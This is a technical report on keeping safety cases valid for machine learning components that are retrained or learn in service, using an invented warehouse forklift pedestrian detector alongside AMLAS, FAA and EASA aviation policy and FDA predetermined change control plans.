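# Assuring Machine Learning Models That Keep Changing in Safety-Critical Systems

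## What a safety case is, and how learning undermines it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways, air-traffic control and military equipment, and a regulator or independent assessor reads them before the system goes into service. Engineers now also write them for machine learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These models seldom stay the same, because their makers retrain them when new data comes in and some keep learning during operation. After every change, the safety case still describes the old model, and engineers have no agreed way to decide how much of the evidence applies to the new one.

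This report often returns to an invented example, a driverless forklift that carries pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. A camera feeds a learned pedestrian detector, which must find 98% of the pedestrians the forklift meets. The forklift meets about 500 a day, so a detector that barely passes will miss about ten a day, and the rest of the forklift must prevent those misses from causing injuries. The maker retrains the detector every month.

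### Claims, evidence and the conditions attached to them

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, often using the standard symbols of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top of the forklift's tree is the claim that the truck is acceptably safe to use in this warehouse. Below it, a strategy describes how to break that claim into smaller ones, for instance by taking each hazard in turn, such as hitting a person or dropping a load. Engineers keep dividing the claims until each is narrow enough to settle with a document. For example, the evidence for the claim "The detector finds at least 98% of pedestrians" is a set of test results.

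Other boxes in the tree state the conditions the argument depends on. Context boxes state what a claim is about: this truck, this warehouse, this version of the detector. Assumptions record what the engineers took for granted, such as ceiling lights that stay on during working hours. Justifications give the reasons for choices, such as why 98% is enough. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only while its context holds. Changing a fact in a context box can therefore break a safety case even if its claims and tests stay the same.

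Writing such a tree from scratch takes a lot of work, so engineers reuse parts that have worked well before. An argument pattern is a piece of the tree with blanks for the names of the system, its requirements and its test reports. Patterns spread good practice, but they also make it easy to reuse an argument that doesn't fit the system, which Paterson and colleagues describe as potentially dangerous.

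### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), sets out a leading method for building a safety case around a learned component. It divides the work into six stages that run alongside ordinary development. Each stage has an argument pattern and produces the documents needed to complete it.

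The method deals mainly with supervised learning. The developers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, where each x is an input such as an image and each y is the right answer for it. They assume an unknown function f produced the answers, and look for a function h that approximates f. Training adjusts the numerical parameters of h to reduce a measure of its error on the examples. The developers hope h will also work on inputs outside the examples, but they can't test every possible input, since a single high-definition video frame contains more than six million numbers. Nobody has written down f either, so the examples serve as the specification that ordinary software would have.

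Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for a car's stop-sign detector. In stage 1, scoping, engineers describe the vehicle, its surroundings and the component's job, then work out what the component must achieve for the whole vehicle to be safe. They start from a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on a careful human driver, and account for how many signs the car will pass, how many frames will show each sign and the car's braking distance. The resulting requirement is to detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. This requirement doesn't depend on machine learning and would apply to any technology that did the same job.

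Stage 2 turns such requirements into quantities that a developer can measure on a model. For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard score that falls when the model misses objects, raises false alarms or places boxes badly. The model has to reach this score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The evidence from this stage is the list of requirements and a record of the expert reviews or simulations used to check that a model meeting them would make the car safe.

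In the third stage, the team assembles development data for training, internal test data for choosing among candidate models, and verification data, which the developers don't see until they think they have finished. The team then has to show that the data is relevant to the place of use, complete across the listed conditions, accurately labelled and suitably balanced between classes. In the worked example, the images come from Germany, so the team must remove signs that do not occur on British roads. It also makes synthetic images of heavy rain because there are too few real ones. The safety case includes the data sets, a log of how the team produced them and the results of these checks.

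Stage 4 is training. Its main product is a development log, where the team records each choice of network and training method, the reason for it, and the results on the internal test data. Training is partly random, so each run produces a different model, and the team picks one of those that pass.

In stage 5, engineers test the chosen model on verification data that deliberately includes a high proportion of hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. Sometimes they can also prove a property mathematically, for example that fog below a certain density will not cause the model to misclassify any image in the verification set. Stage 6 is deployment. The car's computer may store the model's parameters at lower precision than the development machines did, so the team reruns its tests on the real hardware. The team also checks that the whole vehicle works as intended and sets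 up monitoring for the assumptions behind the safety argument.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a sepsis-treatment adviser, a satellite wildfire alarm and an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, which is similar to the forklift. In each case, the evidence applies to one particular set of parameters. Hawkins and colleagues say they focus primarily on offline learning, in which training ends before the model is deployed.

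### Why makers update a model, and how

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons why freezing a model to try to avoid this difficulty is often unattractive. A system in service gathers data, and training on that data may improve the model. The surroundings may also drift away from what the model learned. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model meets in service and the data used to train or test it. Suppose the warehouse staff swap their orange vests for grey jackets. The detector hasn't changed, but its 98% figure came from pictures of people in orange and may not hold for people in grey.

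The safety case for a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change in service, can thus become invalid. In an example from Picardi and colleagues, an object classifier is right 87% of the time, and the safety case assumes that it will encounter the object once every ten hours of operation. If errors are spread evenly across encounters, the classifier makes one error about every 77 hours. If the object instead appears every hour, the classifier makes an error about every eight hours, ten times as often, although its accuracy has not changed and every test report about it is still correct.

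So makers update their models. An update is any change to the learned parameters after someone has accepted the safety case. Updates differ in where the training takes place and what it starts from. In offline retraining, the maker trains a new version away from the working system and then installs it. According to Picardi and colleagues, most machine learning starts from scratch each time. Incremental learning builds the new version from the previous one and new data, which takes fewer resources. Transfer learning, one form of this, keeps large parts of the network fixed and retrains only some layers. A maker can do all of this offline, on a schedule, and examine the finished version before anyone drives with it.

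Online learning removes that opportunity because the parameters change while the system is in use, perhaps after every shift or encounter, with no separate release step. If each forklift in a fleet learns from its own experience, detectors that were identical when they left the factory will soon differ.

Any training that builds on an earlier version risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. This happens because the same parameters serve many purposes. Training on grey jackets adjusts them to improve performance on grey jackets, and if the new data contains no orange vests, nothing corrects the parameters when performance on orange vests drops. The usual precaution is to mix historical data with the new. Picardi and colleagues mention this precaution, but elsewhere they also apply the term "catastrophic forgetting" to retraining from scratch,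 because they say it discards everything the old model had learned. This usage blurs the distinction between losing parameters and losing abilities, and only the loss of abilities matters for the safety of people in the warehouse. A model retrained from scratch on all the old and new data loses its old parameters but may recover every ability it had.

### One retraining of the forklift's detector

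After the staff change into grey jackets, the forklift's maker collects a few thousand pictures of people in the new clothing, labels them, adds them to the old training data and trains a new version of the model offline, starting from the old parameters. The old version had a complete AMLAS safety case. How much of it applies to the new one?

The stage 1 evidence largely still holds. The truck and the hazard are the same, and the requirement to find 98% of pedestrians never referred to a particular model. But the maker's reason for retraining may affect this evidence too. If the warehouse was described as a place where everybody on the floor wears orange, that description is now false. The engineers should also recheck the figure of 500 pedestrians a day, because the argument that 98% is good enough depends on it. At 1,000 pedestrians a day, the same detector would miss twenty people a day.

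Most of stage 2 also remains valid. The translation of "find pedestrians" into a measurable score still works, and the experts who reviewed it don't need to review it again. But the list of conditions under which the score must hold needs a new entry for clothing, and someone has to check that entry.

Only some of the evidence about the stage 3 data still holds. The old images have not changed, so the evidence that their labels are accurate remains valid. They are less relevant, however, because pictures of orange vests now represent the warehouse less well. Balance and completeness are properties of the whole collection, so adding images changes them, and the maker must check them again. The verification data must also include grey jackets. If the developers studied the old version's failures on the verification data and retrained the model to fix them, that data has become part of development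 and can no longer serve as an independent test.

In stage 4, the reasons for choosing this kind of network still apply, but the training record and internal test results do not, because they belong to a different set of parameters. Even retraining on the same data would have produced a different model.

Retraining undermines stage 5 the most. AMLAS ties the claim that the model meets its requirements to a named model and named data sets, which appear as context boxes in the tree. Retraining has replaced the contents of both boxes. The old test results and any proof about the old parameters still hold for the old detector, but they don't cover the new one. Rerunning the old tests on the new version helps, but the overall score can hide new errors. If the verification data contains 5,000 pedestrians, of whom the old version missed 80 and the new one misses 70, the score rises from 98.4% to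 98.6%. Those 70 might all be among the 80 whom the old version missed, or they might all be people it found. In the second case, each is a negative flip, which is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. If most of these people are kneeling to read a label on a bottom shelf, the warehouse has a new hazard even though the test score has improved.

Stage 6 depends on the old model in a way that is easy to overlook. The camera and the onboard computer are unchanged, and evidence about them survives so long as the new version needs no more computing power than the old. But the engineers designed the rest of the truck around the errors they expected from the old detector. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that must be right 80% of the time in a single frame, inside a system that takes the majority verdict over several frames. Take five frames.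 If errors strike each frame independently, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If the detector instead fails on all five frames or on none, the majority vote is right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single frame. A new version could keep the same accuracy per frame but shift from the earlier pattern of errors towards this one. Tests of the model alone would give the same result, but the safety argument for the vehicle would be wrong. Monitors can similarly become unreliable after an update if engineers set their alarm levels from the old version's outputs.

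Hawkins and colleagues therefore require engineers to go through the deployment stage for every update as well as for the first installation. Picardi and colleagues report that current practice goes further, requiring the maker to apply the whole of AMLAS again and write a new safety case, because nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the data will affect a model. This could be unworkable for the forklift. If a full assessment took six weeks and the maker retrained the model every month, each new version would be ready before anyone had approved the previous one.

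### When the learning never stops

If the detector learns online, all the doubts about a single retraining remain, and we also lose several things that the monthly schedule provided without anyone noticing.

A safety case needs, among other things, a fixed system to test, which a model that keeps learning does not provide. If engineers copy a warehouse truck's pedestrian detector on Monday and test the copy for a week, their results apply only to Monday's version. During that week, the truck meets some 3,500 pedestrians and its detector keeps adjusting. Engineers can take new copies as often as they like, but they will never have finished testing the version in use.

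Learning in operation also removes the check on training data. In stage 3, people review the images and labels before training begins. A detector that learns on the job trains on whatever images it collects in the warehouse, and usually nobody labels whether the shape beside the rack was a person. Picardi and colleagues name this lack of correct answers in operation as a main obstacle to monitoring, and it is at least as great an obstacle to learning. The data is also unbalanced. After two weeks of night shifts, the detector has trained on only a few people under artificial light, which makes it likely to get worse at detecting people on the day shift.

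A model that keeps learning also has no release date. With a release date, an assessor can sign off on a specific version, and everyone else can compare the system before and after. Without one, an investigator who wants to know why the truck hit somebody must first reconstruct which parameters it had at that moment, which is possible only if the maker recorded them.

The last loss is the evidence that trucks in a fleet provide about one another. Suppose the warehouse runs twenty trucks. While they share one detector, their combined 10,000 encounters a day all test the same model. A fault found on one truck is present on all of them, and the maker can correct it everywhere at once. When each truck learns separately, there are twenty models with 500 encounters a day each. A single truck needs twenty days to gather the experience that the fleet used to gather in one, and by then its detector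 has changed again. A clean record on truck 7 is no longer much evidence that truck 12 is safe to walk in front of.

### The open problem

Picardi and colleagues limited their proposal to offline retraining, the more tractable case. They suggested keeping the parts of a safety case that an update had not affected and reassessing only the rest. They wrote that continual learning and transfer learning were in sight for many real applications, but that they had no strategy for "partial assurance of incrementally learnt models". They intended to build on AMLAS to develop processes and safety patterns for such models.

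A search up to the start of December 2026 found none of those patterns from the York group, though some may exist. The fullest later account of the method, by Paterson and colleagues in June 2025, applies the deployment stage to every update, as the 2021 guidance did. Citing the 2023 paper, it describes a framework for assurance throughout a component's life as ongoing work, and it lists continuous assurance among its authors' plans. The home page of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation, did not mention the patterns in November 2026, though a home page is weak evidence either way. One work package in RAILS, a project that helped fund the 2023 paper, had the closely related aim of developing an assurance case for systems that keep learning after deployment, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Responsible AI let's make driving boring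 again*.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) had already included a template for a system's adaptation and change over time, so the 2023 admission is best read as applying to York's own method, not the whole field. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, which is a separate problem from handling updates. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), on driverless trains, lists as a challenge how to adapt a safety case automatically when the data or operating conditions change. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) notes that AMLAS has no software support for maintaining the case through such changes, and offers a tool for it. Software can record which claim depends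 on which test report, but determining whether the report still supports the claim after retraining requires evidence about the model. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still listed principled rules for how evidence should evolve after deployment as something researchers had to develop.

Picardi and colleagues do not define partial assurance precisely. From here on it means a justified safety claim for an updated model that rests partly on evidence kept from an earlier version and partly on new evidence. The word "partial" applies to the reassessment and not to the claim. The forklift's new detector must still find 98% of pedestrians, and nobody gets to settle for 95% because the paperwork was lighter. Any solution has to give an answer on five points:

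1. What changed. The maker must be able to state which data it added or removed, how it trained the new version, which parameters moved, and whether the truck or the warehouse changed at the same time.

2. What the change affects. This is the hardest of the five, because a list of altered parameters does not reveal it. Pictures of grey jackets might change how the detector handles a man carrying a ladder. The maker needs some argument that puts a limit on the effect.

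3. Which old evidence still holds. Every retained item needs a reason. For the camera's specification the reason is trivial. To keep an old test result, the maker has to show that the new version behaves like the old one on the inputs in question.

4. What new evidence the claim needs. Picardi and colleagues want the effort to be proportionate to the size of the change. That is sensible as far as it goes, but a small change in the data can make a large change in behaviour, and it is the behaviour that ought to set the amount of testing.

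5. What happens if the judgement is wrong. Sooner or later somebody will keep a test result that should have gone in the bin. If the detector has slipped from 98% to 96%, it misses twenty people a day instead of ten, and most of those misses will pass without an accident or a complaint. The maker has to say how anyone would find out, how many days that would take, and what protects the people on the warehouse floor until then.

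## Freeze the model and assure every version

The simplest approach avoids the hardest of these five points. The maker freezes the model before it goes into service and treats each update as a new version, which somebody must show to be safe before anyone installs it. Engineers assume that an update may have changed anything and test accordingly, so they don't need to work out whether the pictures of grey jackets changed how the detector handles a man carrying a ladder. But testing takes time, and the old version keeps running in the warehouse until they finish. Most disagreement about this approach concerns what happens during that wait.

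### Learned and learning AI

Aviation regulators have stated this position more explicitly than most. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, a frozen model that the developer assures before use, from "learning" AI, a system that learns online. For the FAA, what matters for safety is whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control.

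The FAA asks the developer of a learned system to consider, before approval, the full range of conditions the system will meet during its life. After approval, the manufacturer monitors the system under the aircraft's continued operational safety programme, which finds and corrects problems in aircraft already flying. The manufacturer may record data in flight, train on it and release an update, but every new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA notes that this requirement limits how often a manufacturer can update the system. It therefore wants assurance methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions. That wording allows for a lighter assessment than a complete repeat of the original, but the FAA does not describe what it would involve.

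The FAA writes that for learning AI "it is not possible to qualify each version", and it explains why only briefly. Qualifying a version means showing, by testing and analysis, that that version does its job safely. If a hundred aircraft each fly five times a day and each aircraft's model changes after every flight, the fleet produces 500 versions a day, and each is in use before anyone could begin to test it. The FAA concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning itself, an idea that several research groups have since developed. It suggests this might require active monitoring, repeated certification or new regulations. It gives the work a lower priority and expects it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

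The FAA's reason is mainly that the release step is missing, and where the training takes place matters much less. A forklift could train a copy of its detector overnight on its own computer and keep driving with the approved version until an engineer had tested the copy. The detector in control would still be a learned system. A maker who trained offline but sent each night's result to every forklift without testing it would have most of the problems of learning AI.

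The FAA labelled its roadmap Version I and promised periodic revisions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, an August 2026 paper on certifying neural networks, still cites an FAA report from July 2024. This is weak evidence that the first version was still current.

### The case for freezing

Frozen models are already difficult to assure by aviation's usual methods. An aircraft designer normally breaks each requirement into smaller ones and shows how every piece of the design links to a higher-level requirement. With a neural network, the FAA writes, "those links are broken". The network does simple arithmetic with thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can point to the one that implements "detect the runway in rain". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to the lack of a low-level design connecting the requirements to the trained weights.

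The remaining evidence comes mostly from testing, which makes the argument for freezing stronger than it would be for ordinary software. If engineers could explain why a network works, they might also be able to explain why a small change to it was harmless. They usually can't, so they depend on test results, which a change in the parameters puts in doubt. In 2024 the FAA wrote that industry lacked a method for assuring AI at all. It thought internationally agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. A regulator that allowed learning in flight today would take on the problem of assuring a changing model before it had solved the problem of assuring a fixed one.

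Aviation regulation also relies on the designer to take responsibility for the design. A manufacturer can reasonably do that for parameters it has tested, but much less easily for parameters the model learned during one airline's winter on northern routes. The forklift's maker would be in the same position if, during night shifts in a customer's warehouse, the detector learned to ignore people who crouch. The maker would never have seen the behaviour, and the customer would have no way to understand it.

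Freezing also lets the maker return to an earlier version that an assessor has already accepted. If version 9 turns out to have a fault, for example, the maker can reinstall version 8. An online learner can save copies of its earlier parameters too, but no assessor has accepted any of them. Reinstalling version 8 may still be unsafe, because the maker replaced it for a reason, and the engineers must check that the reason doesn't matter for the few weeks that version 8 is back in use.

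As an argument pattern, the position comes down to four claims about the forklift:

- The detector running on the truck is version 9, unaltered. A digital fingerprint of the parameter file, checked whenever the truck starts, is enough to support this.
- Version 9 finds at least 98% of pedestrians in the warehouse as the safety case describes it. The evidence is a full set of tests on version 9 itself.
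- The warehouse still matches that description.
- If it stops matching, someone will notice and restrict the truck until a suitable version is ready.

Engineers can settle the first two claims before release. The other two must stay true afterwards, and freezing the parameters does not help with that.

### What Europe permits

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise covers offline learning in which the model is "frozen" at the time of approval, and excludes online learning. EASA wrote in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying such papers to certification projects through special conditions, although they are not law.

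Freezing a model doesn't qualify it for every use either. Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware an assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety. In Issue 02, EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning in aircraft only below level B, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. The FAA also wants companies to start with less critical functions. Both regulators are therefore limiting the possible harm as well as the model's freedom to change, so for some years aviation's experience with frozen models will come from relatively undemanding uses.

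EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal, which EASA describes as a response to the EU's AI Act, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers systems that learn from data, both supervised and unsupervised. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that for now it does not permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Developers are to train models offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes, while in-service monitoring checks for deviations in performance. EASA presented this as a deliberate boundary within which companies can innovate, and its phrase "at this stage" suggests that it may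 move the boundary later.

The proposal is not yet binding. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

Meanwhile, EASA has widened its technical guidance. On 3 June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which is open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge, and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Covering reinforcement learning does not imply permission to learn in flight, because a developer can let a model practise a million landings in a simulator, then freeze it and test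 it like any other. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in service, so it gives no sign that the agency has changed its position.

### The industry standard

Companies will also need a standard that explains how to satisfy such rules. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee for this in 2019. Its main document is ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gives the document's scope as guidelines for developing and assuring aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning. The FAA's roadmap lists the committee's work as a standard for learned AI, so it probably won't be much help to a manufacturer hoping to certify a system that learns in flight.

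Publication of the standard has been delayed. The committee finished Draft 7 and released it for comment, as Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification* reported. Comments ran from 1 August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but by that month the target had moved to December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the committee's work programme, gives June 2027 as the target for a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps it leaves in the standard. Aviation has therefore settled on freezing models before finishing the standard for assuring them. Until that standard is finished, the FAA works out the criteria with each applicant,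 project by project.

### When the world changes and the model does not

The main objection is that a frozen model can become unsafe when its surroundings change, as the forklift's detector may have done when the staff put on grey jackets. Freezing ensures that the detector in use is still the version 9 that scored 98.6% in the March tests, but not that it will find people on the warehouse floor in September.

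The FAA's approach is to plan for change at the start and handle unplanned changes as it would for any other equipment. This suits aviation fairly well. EASA's concept paper includes a visual landing guidance system as a use case, and the runway markings such a system looks for change slowly because international rules fix them. Warehouses have no such rules for jackets, and a manager can change the clothing, lighting and layout in one weekend without realizing that this affects the truck's safety case. Aviation's confidence in frozen models therefore comes partly from its unusually orderly environment, which other industries don't gain by adopting the same policy.

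Defenders of freezing reply that frequent offline releases give most of the benefit of continual learning. An example with invented numbers helps show when that is right. Suppose a detector trained on today's data would miss seven of the 500 pedestrians the truck meets each day, and the requirement allows ten misses. As the warehouse gradually changes, each month of age in the training data adds one miss a day. A full assessment takes six weeks and the maker has only one team to do it, so it can install a new version no more than once every six weeks, however often it retrains. Each version's training data is six weeks old when the version is installed and twelve weeks old when it is replaced.

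| Policy over three years | Average misses a day | Misses a day at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Install once, never update | 26 | 44 |
| New assured version every six weeks | 9 | 10 |
| Online learning that adapts instantly and never errs | 7 | 7 |

The assured releases remove 17 of the 19 daily misses that perfect online learning would remove, and the truck stays just within its requirement. The comparison also overstates the benefit of online learning, since no real system adapts instantly and without mistakes.

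But the result depends on how fast the warehouse changes. Let r be the number of extra daily misses for each month of age, A the assessment time in months, T the time between releases, and m the number of misses to spare when the data is fresh, which is three here. The truck meets its requirement throughout only if

r × (A + T) ≤ m.

With r = 1 and both times at about 1.4 months, the left side is 2.8 and the policy works. If the warehouse changes twice as fast, the left side is 5.5. Each new version then has almost no margin on the day the maker installs it and falls below 98% within days. The test report would still show 98.6%, because the test data is as old as the training data. If the maker could cut the assessment to one week and release monthly, the left side would fall to 2.5 and the policy would work even in the fast-changing warehouse, so whether freezing is safe can depend on how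 long assurance takes.

More frequent releases also add a risk that the formula leaves out. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists model updates and changes in operating context among the things AI systems may be sensitive to. If one release in a hundred contained a serious fault that the assessment missed, there would be a 23% chance of installing at least one such release among the 26 in three years. A maker who shortens the assessment to keep up with the warehouse may also miss serious faults more often.

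### Sudden changes

The policy works less well for sudden changes than for gradual ones. Suppose all the staff switch to grey jackets on the same day and detection drops to 90%, so that the truck misses 50 people a day. The maker needs two weeks to collect and label pictures and six more for the assessment. In those eight weeks the truck misses 2,800 people, when its requirement allowed 560.

The lack of labels in operation limits online learning here. The detector can learn from missing a woman in grey only if something else supplies the right answer, such as a laser scanner or a worker who reports the near miss. Without that, it may train on its own wrong outputs and classify grey shapes as background with higher confidence. The FAA worries about this kind of adaptation, in which a system learns something inaccurate and becomes less safe than it was at the start.

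The warehouse also has a quicker remedy than either kind of training. On Monday morning, the manager can stop the trucks, slow them to walking pace or hand out orange vests to wear over the jackets. Aviation regulators can similarly restrict or ground an aircraft while the manufacturer prepares a correction. Online learning should therefore be compared with a frozen model whose use people restrict when conditions change. Restricted trucks move fewer pallets but need not hit more people. This remedy fails if nobody notices the change, and it doesn't help a system that cannot stop. A flight controller meant to compensate for wing damage, for example, has only seconds to adapt, which is too little time to release a new version.

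### How far the evidence goes

Neither regulator supports its policy with measurements of how quickly models get worse in service. The FAA warns that changed conditions may affect performance, and EASA's conference paper lists data drift and performance degradation among the topics authorities should ask applicants about. Neither document compares periodic retraining with continuous updating. The claim that frequent releases supply most of the benefit therefore rests on reasoning like the arithmetic above. The result depends on r, which each maker would have to measure for its own product.

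Makers could measure it easily. The forklift's maker could keep last year's version, run it on labelled pictures from each month since, and plot the misses. To compare the updating policies, it would replay the same year of pictures for each. Each periodic update must take effect only after a realistic assessment period, because skipping that delay would favour periodic retraining. The online version must receive only the labels that would have been available in the warehouse at the time, because perfect, immediate labels would favour online learning. The maker should also report each policy's worst week, because a policy could have a good yearly average despite the eight weeks of grey jackets.

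Until makers have such results, the case for freezing is strong where conditions change slowly or people can safely stop the system, and weaker where neither is true. Freezing would suit many more products if assessments took days instead of weeks. Medical-device regulators have tried to save some of that time by authorising a maker's planned changes in advance.

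## Authorise the changes in advance

A regulator can approve a limited set of future changes, along with the method for testing them, before the maker carries them out. The maker then tests each new version by that method and, if it passes, can put it into service without another application.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed this idea furthest. It calls the document that lists the changes and tests a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Makers hope to avoid ordinary applications, which can take months. Caption Health applied in September 2022 to sell software that measures how well the heart pumps, and FDA took 149 days to authorise it, according to the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). This was the first device of its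 type, so the review probably took longer than a review of an update would. But even a third of that time would be too long to wait for each version if a maker retrains every month.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

FDA generally requires a new application when a maker changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The alternative is for FDA to approve a plan for the changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces this approach to a framework that FDA proposed in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave these plans their own legal basis in December 2022, through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. Under that law, a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The law covers every kind of medical device, including those without AI.

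FDA then wrote guidance for AI devices. It published the final version as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued it under the same title the following August (2025). The guidance is only advice, but FDA can set binding conditions for a type of device. It requires makers of software like Caption Health's to document their planned changes, assess the risks and give users a version history. FDA included the version history partly because a doctor who misunderstands an update may misuse a device that is working correctly.

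### The three parts of a plan

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a model detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms.

In the description of modifications, the maker states what will change. In this example, the maker plans to retrain the model on more data and promises a significant drop in false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that trigger the alarm, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The maker also states how often it expects to update the model, whether people or software will install the new version, and whether every hospital will get the same one.

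The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data and keep the test cases away from the developers, which parts of the model it may retrain, what tests the new version must pass, and how it will install the new version and inform users. The FDA wants the tests to compare the new version with both the original device and the version before it, which makes it harder for small losses in performance to build up over many updates.

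FDA's example uses letters instead of numbers, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two percentage points. The maker must then show that the new version's sensitivity is above 88%, allowing for chance. If we treat the 90% as exact and use one-sided 95% confidence, the alarm must catch at least 896 of 1,000 real emergencies in the test, or 89.6%. With only 200 emergencies, it must catch at least 183, or 91.5%, because chance affects the results of a smaller test more. By approving the margin, FDA accepts that the new version may miss up to 20 more emergencies in every 1,000 in exchange for fewer false alarms.

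The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. It must also cover their effects on the rest of the device. For the alarm, the maker would have to consider whether the extra missed emergencies might occur mostly in one group of patients. A similar assessment for the forklift would have to cover whether a retrained detector still makes its errors independently from frame to frame, since the truck's majority vote depends on that.

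FDA describes two possible outcomes of the retraining. In one, false alarms fall, sensitivity stays within the margin, and the maker installs the update and files the records. In the other, the false-alarm rate and sensitivity are unchanged, but the maker finds that the new model can predict instability before it begins. The maker must submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

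### Which changes qualify

The FDA expects each change to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and to be specific enough to test. It recommends including only a limited number of changes. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from additional makes of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients already within the device's approved use. The device's intended use must stay the same.

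FDA also gives the example of a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its plan allows the maker to add smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum specification, but not to add a heat-sensing camera or offer a version for patients to use without a doctor. By the same reasoning, a plan for the forklift could cover monthly retraining on pictures from the same camera in the same warehouse, including pictures of people in new clothing. Driving the forklift in the yard outside would need a new assessment.

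### When a version fails its test

The maker must state in the protocol that if a change fails a test and the failure is not resolved, it will record the failure and not install the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The maker also cannot install a version under the plan if it followed the wrong procedure, however good the version is. In FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the maker cannot establish the correct answers by the method it promised, so it uses another. It then needs a new application, even though the plan listed the change.

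If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and FDA can seize it or seek a court order. FDA does not intend to re-review the adequacy of changes that follow the plan, so in ordinary use the maker alone decides whether a version has passed. This is less independent than having an outside body assess every version. The records must let an inspector reconstruct the decision later.

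### Automatic updates and local versions

The August 2025 guidance allows plans for both automatic and manual updates, and for versions that differ between sites or patients, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. In the December 2024 text, FDA says it will consider automatic updates case by case because they add complexity, and suggests that makers limit how far such updates may go. For local versions, the maker must explain which local conditions justify a change. The maker of the ventilator software, for example, retrains it for particular sites and installs the new version only there.

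FDA equates automatic updating with "continuous learning", but the two can work very differently. A forklift that trained a copy of its detector overnight could run the agreed tests itself and install the copy only if it passed. This would keep a release step without involving a person. A forklift that learned during a shift would have no such step, which is hard to reconcile with FDA's rule that a failed change must not be installed. A device that adjusted only one alarm threshold during use might still comply, because its maker could test the whole permitted range beforehand, which nobody can do for a model with millions of changing parameters.

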